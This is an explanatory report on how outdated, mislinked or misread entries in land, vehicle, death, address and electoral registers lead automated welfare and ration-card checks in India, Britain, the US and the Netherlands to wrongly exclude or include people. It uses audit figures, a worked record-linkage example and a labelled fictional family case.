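# Errors in registry data feeding automated eligibility decisions

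## What registers are and how eligibility systems use them

Governments keep official lists of who lives in a country, who has died, who owns which land and vehicles, and who earns what. Increasingly they use these lists to decide who may receive food aid, a pension, child benefit or health cover, and who may vote. A computer compares benefit claimants with the people on a list. If it finds something the benefit's rules do not allow, such as a car or a salary above the limit, officials refuse or suspend the claim, or the computer does so automatically. Many of these matches are correct and end payments to people who were not entitled to them. Others rely on an outdated entry or an entry about somebody else, and a family loses a benefit it is entitled to.

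A register is an official list of people, property or events that other public bodies treat as authoritative. In Europe the usual term is "base registry", which the European Commission's *Good practices on access to base registries* defines as a "trusted authentic source of information" under the control of a body that the government appoints. Its examples include registers of persons, companies, vehicles, buildings and roads. In Finland, an act or decree governs each of these registers, according to the state's online service Suomi.fi. SCOOP4C's *Administrative burden*, a page from a European project on sharing records between agencies, explains that officials take an authoritative register to show the correct and current status. Officials therefore know which source to believe when two disagree, but how often the register's entries are right has to be measured separately.

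The register keeper is the body that maintains a register, and the deciding agency is the body that grants, refuses, suspends or ends an entitlement. The two are often different. In India, a regional transport office keeps the vehicle register, while a state food department decides who holds a ration card, which entitles a household to subsidised grain. The transport office records vehicles to license and tax them. An outdated entry causes it little trouble because another department is responsible for the grain.

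Agencies that decide eligibility use other bodies' registers partly to spare people paperwork. The European Commission promotes a "once-only principle", under which offices reuse what a citizen has already told the state instead of asking again. Agencies also use registers because they cannot take every claim form on trust. A claimant with a car has a motive to leave it off the form, and the transport office's list of vehicles does not depend on the claimant's honesty.

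### The path of one record

Vehicle rules are common in Indian food aid. Households in Tamil Nadu with a car or an air conditioner risk losing their priority ration cards under rules the state released in December 2026, according to the Tamil-language newspaper Dinamani (2026). Kerala set its criteria in a 2017 order and is considering whether to relax the limits on vehicles, house size and land, as Onmanorama's *Kerala to review Priority Ration Card eligibility* (2026) reported.

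Suppose a widow named Kamala lives with her son Selvam, his wife and their two children on a priority ration card. Their state's only rule is that a household that owns a four-wheeled vehicle is ineligible. Selvam used to drive a small van for a living and sold it to a dealer in 2023. The family and the rule are fictional, but each step that follows has real counterparts.

The register changes only when somebody reports the sale to the transport office and a clerk enters it. The dealer promised to file the papers but never did, so the van stayed registered in Selvam's name.

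Two years later the food department decides to check its cards. It works from a copy of the vehicle register instead of querying the register directly. If Selvam gets the entry corrected a month later, the food department will not know until it takes the next copy.

The next step is record linkage, which means deciding which entries in different registers belong to the same person. The vehicle register has the owner's name, his father's name and an address. The food department's database has a card number and the names of the household's members. A program correctly matches the Selvam who owns the van to the Selvam on Kamala's card. It then applies the rule and marks the card because a member of the household has a four-wheeled vehicle. This mark is a flag, the output of a match or rule that identifies a person as possibly ineligible.

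Deciding agencies handle flagged cases differently. In one Indian exercise, the central food department drew up a list and sent it to the states, which were to verify each case before deleting anyone. The exercise removed about 22.5 million people in four to five months, including owners of four-wheelers, according to The Week's *Govt prunes around 2.25 cr ineligible beneficiaries under food law* (2025). Under other procedures, the agency acts before hearing from the person. In September 2026 the Indian government announced that it would disable 15.8 million "inactive" ration cards from October and give the holders three months to prove their eligibility through an electronic identity check, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million 'inactive' ration cards from October* (2026).

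Kamala's state also acts before notifying her, so she learns of the decision when the ration shop turns her away. At the food office she objects that the family has no van, and the clerk tells her he cannot change the vehicle register. The transport office can, but it requires papers from the dealer. She has to succeed at both offices before she gets grain again, and neither is responsible for her whole problem.

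### Four places where error enters

Kamala's case involves a register error, which is an entry that is wrong, missing or out of date in the register itself. The entry was true until 2023 and false afterwards. Unreported events cause errors of this kind even when no clerk makes a mistake.

The link can fail even when every entry is correct. Suppose Selvam never owned a van, but another Selvam in the same district, whose father has the same name, owns one. A program that confuses the two makes a linkage error by attaching a correct entry to the wrong person. People in the Indian state of Telangana reported such false links when a matching system credited them with cars they did not own. The opposite error, a missed link, is a failure to attach an entry to the right person. Which error hurts the claimant depends on the rule. Under "no grain if we find a vehicle", a false link excludes an eligible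 family, while a missed link lets a car owner stay. Under "no payment unless the records match", a missed link can leave an eligible claimant unpaid. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) gives an example from India's rural employment scheme. Many Adivasis, members of India's indigenous peoples, have several names with different spellings, and a one-letter difference between the name on a worker's job card and the name under her national identity number can cost her her wages.

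An agency can also draw the wrong inference from an accurate entry. Suppose the van is in Selvam's name because his employer could not get a loan and asked him to sign. The entry is accurate and correctly linked to him, but it records whose name the vehicle is registered in, while the rule depends on who owns it. British officials made a similar mistake when they treated a trip abroad with no recorded return as emigration and stopped the family's child benefit.

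People often confuse this complaint with one about the rule itself. If Selvam owns the van and earns his living with it, the family may be poor and still ineligible, because the rule treats a vehicle as a sign of wealth. Amnesty International calls such methods proxy means-testing, in which officials judge need from visible characteristics such as housing, livestock or household goods. When a proxy misjudges a family, correcting records will not help, and the remedy is to change the rule, as Kerala may do.

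The last place is the action taken on the flag. An officer who visited Kamala's house would see that there is no van, and the outdated entry would do no harm. If the food department stops the grain because of the flag alone, the family loses it over a mistake that a short visit could have caught. The result is the same if an officer approves every flag without checking, although on paper a person made the decision.

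### The two errors and the case for automation

Kamala's loss is a wrongful exclusion, in which an eligible person is refused, suspended or removed. In a wrongful inclusion, an ineligible person is accepted or kept on. Her neighbour would be an example, because the rule misses the new car he runs, which is registered to his brother in another state. In an answer in the Parliament of India, a minister acknowledged reports of both errors in the ration system: eligible households going without cards and ineligible ones receiving them.

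These systems exist because of wrongful inclusion. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) overpaid an estimated £9.9 billion in the financial year ending in 2026, or 3.2% of its benefit spending, according to a summary of the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). In Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, the rate was 8.5%, down from a peak of 14.7% in 2021–22. Fraud and error had by then embarrassed the department for decades. State auditors had qualified their opinion on its accounts for the 37th year in a row, according to a hearing in the UK Parliament. The department presents data analytics as part of its answer.

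Amnesty International takes a less charitable view, arguing that austerity and politicians' claims that welfare fraud was out of control pushed states towards these tools. Both accounts can be true. The British estimates come from samples of actual claims, so the losses are real, but the estimates also show where officials focus. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026) explains that the department reports fraud and error in four categories, three for overpayments and one for underpayments. When a household wrongly loses a benefit, the error looks like a saving until somebody checks.

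The other common argument for automation is that it reduces corruption, above all in India, where the state has long distributed grain through ration shops. A shop or a relative can draw grain on a dead person's card. When Delhi cancelled 179,825 ration cards, officials counted 4,987 people using the cards of the dead and 29,391 benefiting through duplicates, according to The Pioneer's *Delhi govt cancels 1.79 lakh ration cards for violating eligibility criteria* (2026). These counts come from the verification exercise they are used to justify, so they are weaker evidence than an independent audit would be. It is doubtful that automation removes the middlemen. The lawyer and researcher Divij Joshi told Rebelo that people now depend on enrolment agents and service-centre staff, as well as the shopkeeper, to get their entitlements.

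### Database rules and trained models

Most of the checks described so far need no artificial intelligence. Delhi uses a database rule. About 144,000 of the cancelled cards belonged to households over the income limit, based on a tax authority statement that a member earned more than 600,000 rupees a year. Citizen Matters reported that Karnataka's food department worked with the transport office to find priority-card holders who owned four-wheelers, which is almost exactly Kamala's rule. Such a rule always gives the same answer for the same data, and a clerk with both lists could repeat it by hand, but it can still be wrong about thousands of people.

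AI is used at three points in eligibility work. One is linking records across registers. Amnesty International explains that rule-based matching requires a name to be spelled and stored identically in both databases. Trained record linkage, which companies often sell as "entity resolution", tolerates differences. The software cleans the data and discards pairs of records that cannot match. It then compares the remaining pairs field by field, estimates how likely each pair is to describe the same person, and groups the matching records.

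The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record*, a British transparency record, describes the Splink software as of June 2025. Splink links court, prison and probation records, and has no part in benefit claims. The ministry rejected rule-based linking because rules missed too many true matches and became hard to manage on complex data. It now runs some of this linkage weekly, and in a later post the Ministry of Justice (2026) describes keeping the output auditable and recoverable from week to week as harder than getting the software to run once.

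Splink uses the Fellegi–Sunter model, the standard statistical model for the task. For each field the model needs two numbers: *m*, the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person, and *u*, the probability that it agrees when they belong to different people. Agreement multiplies the odds of a match by *m*/*u*:

odds of a match = starting odds × (*m*/*u* for name) × (*m*/*u* for father's name) × …

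The figures in this example are made up. The vehicle register has 50,000 owners in Selvam's district, so the starting odds that a given owner is Selvam are about 1 to 50,000. If *m* is 0.9 and *u* is 1 in 300 for both his name and his father's name, each agreement multiplies the odds by 270. If both names agree, the odds rise to about 1.5 to 1, a probability of 59%. If the year of birth agrees too, with *m* at 0.9 and *u* at 1 in 50, the probability rises to over 98%. If it disagrees, the probability falls to about 13%.

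The basic model treats the fields as independent. In communities where families reuse the same few names for fathers and sons, chance matches are more common than the model predicts, so the score is too high.

Somebody must then choose the threshold above which the software treats two records as the same person. Under a rule that excludes car owners, a lower threshold identifies more of them but also wrongly flags more people who share their names. Amnesty International argues that governments have an incentive to set it low, since the system has to pay for itself in savings. This argument rests on motive, because Amnesty tried to audit one such product but could not get access, and outsiders don't know what threshold it used. Measuring the errors is hard even for people with access. The Ministry of Justice has people label sample pairs of records, but warns that they cannot be sure whether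 two records match either.

The second use of AI is risk scoring. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a record from December 2025, describes a classifier trained on past cases that estimates the probability that a request for an advance payment is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who decides without seeing a score or knowing that the model made the referral. Some referrals come from a random control group. The department reports that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk. According to a DWP letter to the Public Accounts Committee, the model directly saved under £5 million in three years, from around 7,000 requests that staff rejected after review. The department made 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone, and it credits its wider controls with preventing much more.

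Kamala's flag is based on an entry about a van, which she can dispute. A high risk score, by contrast, means that a claim resembles earlier fraudulent ones, and there may be no false entry to correct.

The third use is reading documents. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes a language-model system that reads about 25,000 scanned letters and documents a day to identify people who may need urgent help, but does not judge eligibility. In the United States, the Social Security Administration is improving a tool that analyses the medical language in disability claims, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses machine learning to retrieve evidence and fill in parts of draft memos about toxic exposure. According to Nextgov's *VA is increasingly looking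 to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026), a department spokesman said the tool makes no decisions about claims. Such tools can still influence a decision, since an official working from a retrieved file may never see a page the software missed.

A British minister made the same distinction in July 2025, telling Parliament that the DWP does not use AI in place of human judgement to determine or deny a payment (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2025). The statement covers only AI, so an ordinary database rule can stop a payment without human judgement and not contradict it.

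Official descriptions do not always make clear which kind of system an agency is using. In September 2026 Kerala began to re-examine the priority cards of households in which somebody files an income-tax return, and the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) describes the check as using "AI technology". Finding taxpayers on a list of cardholders might take a trained linkage model or just one database query on a shared identity number. In such cases, Joshi advises asking which system the agency used and where its data came from. A family that wants its card back needs this information because the tax office can correct a wrong income figure but not a bad match in the food department's software.

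## How accurate ownership registers are: land, vehicles and companies

Researchers can measure how often a register is wrong by comparing a sample of its entries with the land, vehicles or companies they describe. Indian researchers have done this for land in several states since 2017, and the share of entries with the wrong name ranged from almost none to almost all.

An Indian land register consists of a map of parcel boundaries and a written record of each parcel's owners, area, use and some of the loans secured on it. State revenue departments built these registers mainly to tax farmland. The Standing Committee on Rural Development and Panchayati Raj's *Implementation of Digital India Land Records Modernization Programme (DILRMP)* (2026), a report to Parliament, lists farm credit, crop insurance, disaster relief and welfare schemes among their current uses.

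By January 2026, Indian states had computerised 99.8% of their written land records and digitised 97.4% of their maps, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*. These percentages count records copied onto a computer, whether or not the entries are correct. The Department of Land Resources, which funds the work, told the committee that digitising without new field surveys may preserve old errors.

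### Owners' names

The most encouraging result comes from Maharashtra, where Narayanan, Shaikh and colleagues studied about 100 parcels in the Mulshi and Palghar subdistricts in May 2017 (*Do digitised land records mirror reality?*, 2018). They copied each parcel's register entry, visited the land, interviewed the owner or a relative and made local enquiries. For all but one parcel, they found an owner named in the register.

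This was a lenient test. About 61% of the parcels had several owners, and a record passed if the researchers could identify one of them, even if the record also listed a dead brother or left out a sister. The team also picked villages with many recent sales, and 62% of the respondents had bought or inherited their land in the previous three years. Recent buyers have a strong reason to get the register updated, so the sample probably makes the register look more accurate than it is.

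A companion study in Himachal Pradesh, *A Pilot Impact Assessment of the Digital-India Land Records Modernisation Programme* (Gupta and Prabhakar, 2017), found more errors. It was done for the National Council of Applied Economic Research (NCAER), a research institute in Delhi, and covered 50 randomly chosen parcels in each of two areas. Recorded ownership differed from the situation on the ground for 34% of parcels in rural Shimla and 6% in Baddi, according to Prabhakar's *Impact assessment of Digital India Land Records Modernisation Programme*. She attributes the differences largely to sales and inheritances that were never entered in the register.

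NCAER has since cited a much higher figure from Himachal Pradesh, 49%. NCAER's *Methodology and Process* defines this as the share of plots where actual possession differed from recorded possession, not the share with the wrong owners recorded. Possession means using the land or living on it, which an owner may leave to somebody else. In 72% of those cases the register named all the co-owners but fewer of them held the land. If four siblings inherit a field and one stays to farm it, the register can list the owners correctly while misstating who uses the land. The average ownership mismatch across the two areas was 20%.

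The Department of Land Resources later commissioned a study that allows comparison between villages. *Quality of Land Records* (2024), by the Administrative Staff College of India (ASCI), checked records against conditions on the ground in ten villages. The researchers set out to cover every parcel in six villages and sampled 35 to 132 parcels in each of the other four.

| Village | State or territory | Records with an out-of-date owner | Part caused by the owner's death |
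|---|---|---|---|
| PM Kandrika | Andhra Pradesh | 0% | 0% |
| Kollengode | Kerala | 2% | 2% |
| Peruvanthanam | Kerala | 4% | 4% |
| Tuma Bahra | Chhattisgarh | 11% | 11% |
| Sulthanapuram | Andhra Pradesh | 17% | 7% |
| Mlappara | Kerala | 33% | 20% |
| Birkona | Chhattisgarh | 37% | 37% |
| Nelliyampathy | Kerala | 80% | 17% |
| Agatti | Lakshadweep | 98% | 90% |
| Kavaratti | Lakshadweep | 100% | 33% |

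Both columns give shares of all the records checked, taken from the study's village tables. The study's figures are inconsistent in places. Its opening summary puts Mlappara at 18% and Kollengode at 30%, which differs from the village tables, while its concluding chapter matches them. Some of the samples are tiny, and the percentages for Kollengode and Peruvanthanam each represent a single owner.

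An average of the ten villages would not estimate the error rate for India, because ASCI chose villages that would bring out each state's problems. Mlappara and Nelliyampathy are forest villages where the boundary between private and state land has been in dispute for decades. On the Lakshadweep islands, landowners were protesting over land that the government claims, and many refused to talk to the researchers. PM Kandrika had a perfect score, but the state had surveyed the village afresh in 2023. Its score shows how accurate a new register can be, but not how accurate it will be after a generation of deaths and sales.

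Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as correct. The Indian Institute for Human Settlements' *Evaluation of Quality of Land Records* (2025), a draft report on Haryana, covers 100 parcels in two villages. Under the state's own procedures, 89 of the written records were correct, but only 51 were accurate and up to date in reality. Much of the gap comes from procedures that let the register omit events or record them late, so officials can follow the rules and still keep misleading records.

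The institute's *Evaluation of Quality of Land Records* for Bihar, also a draft, covers another 100 parcels in two villages. In 43% of the records, an inheritance had not been recorded, and some of these still named ancestors from three generations back. A further 8% had another ownership mismatch, so about half of the records did not reflect actual ownership.

A much larger survey seems to contradict these findings. NCAER's *Study on Evaluation of Quality of Land Records* (2025) covers 1,342 owners in eight villages of Punjab, Chandigarh, Delhi and Rajasthan. Most were satisfied that the written record was right about ownership, possession and area, and NCAER puts the error rate at about 2% to 3%. It adds that even this rate would affect a very large number of people among millions of landowners.

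The difference may partly reflect real variation between the states, but the methods also differ. NCAER relied on what owners told its interviewers, and people do not always regard an outdated record as a problem. In Bihar, a third of the respondents whose records were out of date said it did not matter, because the family managed the land peacefully among themselves. Asking such people whether they are satisfied will not reveal the outdated record. NCAER's low figure is therefore better evidence of how few owners feel wronged than of how often an automated check of the register would give the wrong answer.

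### Area, loans and land use

Maharashtra's register was much less accurate on area than on names. The researchers measured each parcel with a handheld GPS device and again with a surveyor's laser instrument. The measured area differed from the recorded area by more than 20% for 51 out of 100 parcels by GPS and 48 by laser. Only about a quarter were within 5% by laser, the more accurate method. In Himachal Pradesh, the recorded area was more than 5% off for 78% of parcels in rural Shimla and 52% in Baddi.

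Narayanan and colleagues attribute these discrepancies mainly to owners who did not know the true extent of their land, rather than to register errors. Boundary stones had disappeared, and some owners pointed to a larger field that had once included their parcel. The measurements therefore show that the register differs from the owner's account, but not which is wrong.

Loan entries also often differed from owners' accounts. The two agreed for 27 of 50 parcels in Mulshi and 17 of 52 in Palghar, though the comparison is rough because 28% of respondents did not answer the questions about loans and other claims on the land. Recorded land use matched actual use in 95% of the Maharashtra cases but differed for about a third of the parcels in Himachal Pradesh, mostly because farmland had been converted to other uses.

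### Why the entries fall behind

Inheritance is the most common cause of outdated land records in these studies. A buyer has a deed to register and wants proof of the purchase, but when an owner dies, the record may not change until the heirs come forward with a death certificate and agree on who the heirs are. Many heirs see no reason to do so. Of the Bihar respondents with outdated records, 23% did not know about the procedure or why they needed it, and 35% had an update pending for a long time and complained of the cost or tedium. In Haryana, most heirs apply only when they need to, for instance before selling.

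Better software has fixed part of the problem. In Chhattisgarh a registered sale automatically starts an update of the land record, and officials completed 98.3% of the year's update requests within the same year. But the state's performance figures leave out changes that nobody reports, and in Birkona 37% of the records named an owner who was dead. ASCI recommends at least marking the records of owners who have died, using death certificates where both databases hold the same identity number.

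Land records can also miss sales. Lakshadweep's registration offices have no link to its land records, so a buyer who has registered a deed must apply again at the village office. In Kavaratti, unrecorded sales accounted for 43% of the parcels, and some present owners did not know the person named in the register. The territory's land law still presumes that every entry in the published record is correct until someone proves otherwise.

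In the forest villages, land records are out of date because the state obstructs transfers. Owners in Nelliyampathy need a certificate from the forest department before they can transfer land, and that department disagrees with another about whose land it is. Almost half the parcels there had changed owners through a registered sale that the land record did not show. In Sulthanapuram, sales of small house plots do not reach the land register because Andhra Pradesh's revenue department keeps records of farmland.

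Families often divide a field among themselves without asking the state to redraw the map, which causes further errors. In Haryana, 84 of the 100 parcels had joint owners, and for 54 of those the owners had an informal understanding about who held which part. The maps matched actual possession for only 38% to 54% of parcels. Bihar does not divide the map when it splits a written record, so several records can share one plot number. In the Bihar village of Nirpur, a survey from 1906–07 shows 94 parcels, while a new state survey found 242.

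Loan records go out of date because banks reliably tell the land office when they lend against a parcel but are less regular about reporting repayment, as Narayanan and colleagues found. The record also keeps showing the original sum as the borrower pays it off in instalments. Borrowers seldom correct the record themselves, partly because the land office is hard to reach.

Some errors arise when clerks copy paper records onto a computer. In Bihar, 6% of the land records had a blank or a zero where the account and plot numbers should be, and 5% were not online at all. Andhra Pradesh made 134,399 corrections to its land records in 2023–24, most often to the owner's name.

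Software can also misread an entry that a person would understand. After a sale in Haryana, the clerk leaves the old owner's name in the ownership column and adds the number of the update order under remarks. The buyer's name goes into the ownership column only when the state revises the register, every five years. An experienced clerk knows to check the remarks, but software that copies the ownership column will treat the seller as the owner.

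Kerala has a similar problem. It gives each landowner an account number, which remains after the owner has sold all their land. Of 30.55 million accounts, only about 16.7 million belong to current landowners. An agency that treated an account as proof of landownership would be wrong for the other 45%.

### Vehicle and company registers

None of these studies covers vehicles or companies, and their percentages do not apply to those registers, partly because land often passes by inheritance while vehicles usually change hands by sale. Complaints, such as those about vehicles wrongly listed under families in Haryana, show that errors occur but not how often. An agency that relies on a vehicle register needs an error rate measured on that register.

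Researchers could check a vehicle register by noting number plates at the roadside and then trying to find each vehicle's registered keeper. This is relatively easy, but it misses every vehicle that somebody has scrapped without telling the transport office. A household can lose its grain because of a scrapped van still on the register as easily as because of a sold one. To catch both, researchers would have to pick entries from the register at random and ask the people named whether they still have the vehicle.

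An accurate register entry may name someone who does not own the vehicle, as with the van that Selvam signed for on his employer's behalf. Britain registers a vehicle's keeper, the person responsible for taxing it, and the registration certificate states that it is not proof of ownership. If a driver is still paying for a car in instalments, the finance company may own it while the driver is registered as keeper.

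Company registers depend on what companies file. For most of its history, Companies House, which keeps the register of British companies, had little power to question the information it received. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 allowed it to query and reject filings, and required directors and the people who control companies to verify their identity. These checks should reduce the number of invented directors, but they do not show whether a company trades or pays its director anything. Someone who set up a company for a shop that failed may remain its director for years and earn nothing from it.

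### What each field can safely decide

A name in a land register is good evidence that the person owned the land at some point. Whether they still own it depends on how the register keeper handles deaths and sales, so the date of the last change matters. An entry that a buyer had updated last year deserves more trust than one unchanged since 1970. Before acting on an old entry, an agency can check whether the named owner is alive. That check would have exposed every outdated record that ASCI found in Birkona and Tuma Bahra.

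The harm caused by an outdated owner's name depends on the eligibility rule, as it does with linkage errors. Suppose a farmer dies and his daughter takes over the field without updating the record. If a scheme pays only registered landowners, she loses money she should receive. If a food programme excludes landowners, she appears to have no land and may keep a card she does not qualify for. Under the same programme, someone who has sold their land but is still registered as its owner loses food aid.

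For jointly owned land, a program also needs to know the size of each owner's share. Haryana's records state it, Bihar's do not, and Chhattisgarh's do so only after the owners have formally partitioned the land. If five siblings are listed as owners of a two-hectare parcel, a program that credits each of them with the full area will count ten hectares for the family instead of two.

Recorded area can settle clear cases but not close ones. Suppose a scheme excludes households with more than two hectares. A family recorded as having 2.2 hectares may really have 1.8, a difference of 18%, and about half the parcels in Maharashtra were further off than that. The agency would need to measure the land before refusing the family. A family recorded as having ten hectares would be over the limit even if the true area were half as large, so the agency would not need to measure its land.

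A loan entry in the land register shows that a bank once lent against the land but not how much the owner still owes, so the agency has to ask the bank. It also has to visit the land to find out who farms it, because the register may list four owners when only one may live from the harvest.

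## How accurate registers of people are: deaths, addresses and earnings

Registers of people go out of date faster than land registers because people move house and change jobs far more often than fields change hands. Auditors have repeatedly examined the death records kept by the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits. SSA's master database, the Numident, holds a record for every Social Security number the agency has issued, about 531 million by March 2023. Each record has a name, a date of birth, a date of death if SSA has entered one, and often a citizenship status, which causes separate problems for voters.

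SSA uses the Numident to produce the Death Master File, a list of people who have died. It shares the list with other federal agencies so they can stop payments to those people. The Department of Commerce sells a shorter version to banks and other customers.

### Living people recorded as dead

SSA posted 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and found 12,504 of them, or 0.22%, to be wrong, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026). The auditors also found that 24,219 living beneficiaries had at least one false death record between January 2020 and December 2024.

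These errors arise in two ways. Sometimes the death is real, but a Social Security Administration (SSA) employee types the wrong Social Security number and enters it on a stranger's record. In other cases the report is false, because a relative, a bank, another agency or a person who manages someone else's benefit has made a mistake. According to a 2008 audit quoted in SSA's *Social Security Provides Update about its Death Record* (2025), SSA treated reports from funeral homes and relatives as verified and posted them at once. States have since become the main source of death reports. The number of errors from each cause is unknown, because employees who corrected false deaths often failed to note the reason.

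The 5.6 million postings exceed the roughly three million deaths in the United States each year, presumably because SSA also entered many deaths from earlier years. Nobody is likely to dispute the death of a person born in 1890, so nearly all the errors may have come from the three million or so ordinary reports. If they did, about 0.4% of those reports were wrong, almost twice the headline rate. In a 2025 statement, SSA put the share at less than a third of 1%, based on more than three million reports a year.

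All of these are rates of discovered errors. SSA counts a false death only after somebody notices it and SSA accepts that the person is alive. The SSA Office of the Inspector General (2026) describes the 12,504 errors as ones that SSA "subsequently determined". A pensioner notices when the next payment fails to arrive. A healthy 30-year-old may find out years later, when a bank refuses a loan, and somebody who has left the country may never find out. Errors made in December 2025 had also had little time to come to light. The relationship is simple:

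discovered rate = true rate × share of errors discovered so far

If only half the errors have been found, the true rate is 0.44%. The discovered rate is therefore a lower bound, except that SSA may sometimes remove a correct death record, which would make the count of errors too high. Government Executive's *Mistakes sharing death data could cost taxpayers* reported that auditors have caught employees doing this.

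*Follow-up on Deceased Beneficiaries and Recipients with No Death Information* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2022) provides direct evidence of undiscovered errors. It identified 15,764 people whose payment records showed a death between July 2013 and December 2019 but whose Numident records showed none. The auditors examined 50 of these cases at random and found one person alive. That is 2%, but with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 11%. The auditors had also chosen records that contradicted each other, where errors are likelier, so the result cannot be applied to the whole Death Master File. It does show that false deaths can stay on file for months or years.

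Measuring the true rate would take a random sample of all recorded deaths and a death certificate, or a living person, for each one.

### Deaths missing from the register

SSA's records omit far more deaths than they are known to report falsely. *Numberholders Age 112 or Older Who Did Not Have a Death Entry* (2015), an audit by SSA's Office of the Inspector General, found about 6.5 million people aged 112 or older with no recorded death. Only 35 people that old were known to be alive worldwide.

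The SSA Office of the Inspector General later lowered its age cutoff to 100. Its *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023) found 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no recorded death, although the Census Bureau estimated that only about 86,000 people aged 100 or over lived in the United States. About 13.3 million of them would have been older than the oldest known living person. The auditors believe that most of the 18.9 million died decades ago, before electronic reporting. SSA staff had already recorded about 1.7 million of the deaths, but under another Social Security number belonging to the same person.

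Strict matching causes some of the gaps. Until December 2015, SSA's software did not copy a death from the payment record to the Numident if the two records differed too much in name, date of birth or gender. It allowed one missing letter or two swapped letters. In the 2022 sample, 33 of the 47 missing deaths had failed this test. Looser matching would have captured more of them, but would also have put more deaths on the records of living people.

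An unrecorded death costs money only if somebody draws a benefit in the dead person's name. SSA was paying benefits to about 44,000 of the 18.9 million. There are more living centenarians than that, so many of these payments may have been correct. The auditors worried more about agencies and banks that rely on the Death Master File to detect fraud.

Three correct calculations using the same 18.9 million records give very different rates because each measures something different. SSA officials divided the records by all the numbers ever issued and got 3.6%. The auditors compared them with the 137 million deaths in the file and concluded that it omitted more than one in ten of the dead. The people SSA was paying made up 0.2% of the 18.9 million.

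SSA could close most of the gap by presuming that everyone above a certain age is dead. It considered this after the 2015 audit and estimated the cost at $5.5 million to $9.7 million. It decided not to, partly because the agency would benefit little and partly because some living people might be added to the death list.

The 2015 audit offers some support for that fear. The auditors searched for people recorded as 112 or older with reported earnings of more than $1,000 in 2008–2012 and found 71 cases. In 34, somebody appeared to be using a dead person's name and number. In the other 37, SSA's records indicated that the worker was born in June 1901 or later, according to Government Executive's *How Many 112-Year-Olds Are Still Living, According to SSA?* (2015). A rule based on recorded age alone would probably have listed those 37 workers as dead. They were a tiny fraction of the 6.5 million,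 but the search could only find people with earnings.

SSA and its auditors had a similar dispute about deaths that SSA had recorded but not shared. In 2016 the auditors found that SSA had left about 8.7 million people out of the Death Master File even though the Numident had their dates of death. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-up Review of Numident Death Information* (2024), SSA had since added about 7.7 million of them but was still leaving out 941,383. The auditors accepted SSA's reasons for only 3% of these omissions.

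SSA excluded 455,223 people who had a second Social Security number because it feared publishing a living person's details, but in more than half of these cases both records showed a death. It left out another 198,129 because part of the date of death was an "X", which clerks had typed when the paper file was illegible or incomplete. The auditors replied that an unknown date of death does not mean the person is alive. The remaining 262,182 cases involved relatives who had drawn survivors' benefits and whose names had failed SSA's screening rules. SSA must confirm a death before it pays such benefits, so the auditors saw no reason to doubt these deaths.

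SSA refused to add the records. It argued that the file is valuable because it is accurate, that somebody would have to review each case by hand, and that it could not spare the staff. The auditors replied that almost none of these people had had any earnings in 25 years.

However, SSA was paying 98 of them. By April 2024 it had stopped payments to 14 and added their deaths to the file, and it agreed to review the other 84. Until they are reviewed, each of those 84 could be a dead person SSA is still paying or a living person wrongly recorded as dead.

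### Addresses in the Dutch population register

Addresses change more often than other personal details. Dutch municipalities record where each resident lives, and public bodies use the population register to send voting passes, collect taxes and pay benefits. Housing benefit, for example, depends on the joint income of the people registered at an address. If a son moves out without telling the municipality, his wages may still count against his mother's claim.

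CBS, the Dutch statistics office, has measured the accuracy of these addresses since 2016 using a nationwide random sample. *Adreskwaliteit 2021* (Pagen, Bouhuijs and colleagues, 2022) describes the third round, which CBS carried out for the interior ministry. Interviewers set out to visit 2,500 addresses in October and November 2021, and the calculation used 2,027 of them. At each one, the interviewer asked a resident to name everybody who lived there or used it as a postal address. The interviewer then consulted a list of the registered residents' birth dates and genders and asked about anyone on it the resident had not named.

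The register was correct for 97.4% of people (margin of error 96.7% to 98.0%). The other 2.6% corresponds to about 465,000 people nationally. Most of them did not live at their registered address, and a few had confused their home address with their postal address.

The result for addresses was lower, at 95.2%. An address counts as correct only if everybody registered there lives there and nobody else does, so one person's unreported move within the country usually makes two addresses wrong, the old one and the new one. The figure for people leaves out unregistered residents to avoid counting the same person twice. The address figure is the relevant one for an agency that pays benefits to households, because one wrong resident can change the whole household's entitlement.

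The home visits could overstate the errors. Interviewers failed to find 100 registered people, and 38 of these had registered at the address after CBS drew the sample. Those 38 were not on the interviewers' lists, so interviewers did not ask about them, and some may have lived there without the resident mentioning them. Other residents declined to answer for privacy reasons.

On the other hand, residents with an unregistered lodger or partner may not have mentioned them. The sample also left out care homes and other institutions, the Wadden Islands, and some tower blocks in Amsterdam that CBS considered unsafe for its interviewers. Nobody answered at 196 of the addresses visited. The researchers weighted the results for age, origin and other characteristics, but weighting cannot fully correct for missing people who are hard to find because they have moved.

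The error rate also depends heavily on age. The register was wrong for 5.2% of people aged 15 to 24 and for 1.0% of those aged 65 or over, so a pension office and a student grants office using the same register would face very different error rates. The share of people recorded correctly had risen from 96.3% in 2018, with the biggest improvement among people aged 15 to 24, many of whom are students. Pagen and colleagues warn that the pandemic may have affected this result and that only a later study can show whether the improvement lasts.

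### Electoral registers in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no population register, but local officials keep registers of voters. The Electoral Commission, an independent body that oversees elections, measures the accuracy and completeness of these registers. Accuracy is the share of entries that are correct. An entry is inaccurate if, for example, the person has died or moved away. Completeness is the share of eligible people who are registered at their current address.

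The Electoral Commission's *Report on the accuracy and completeness of the electoral registers* (2023) puts the 2022 register for parliamentary elections in Great Britain at 89% accurate and 86% complete. In Northern Ireland it was 86% accurate and 84% complete. Across the United Kingdom, almost 8 million people were missing or incorrectly registered, especially young people, private renters and people who had recently moved. A minister still cited this research when asked about the register in March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electoral Register* (2026).

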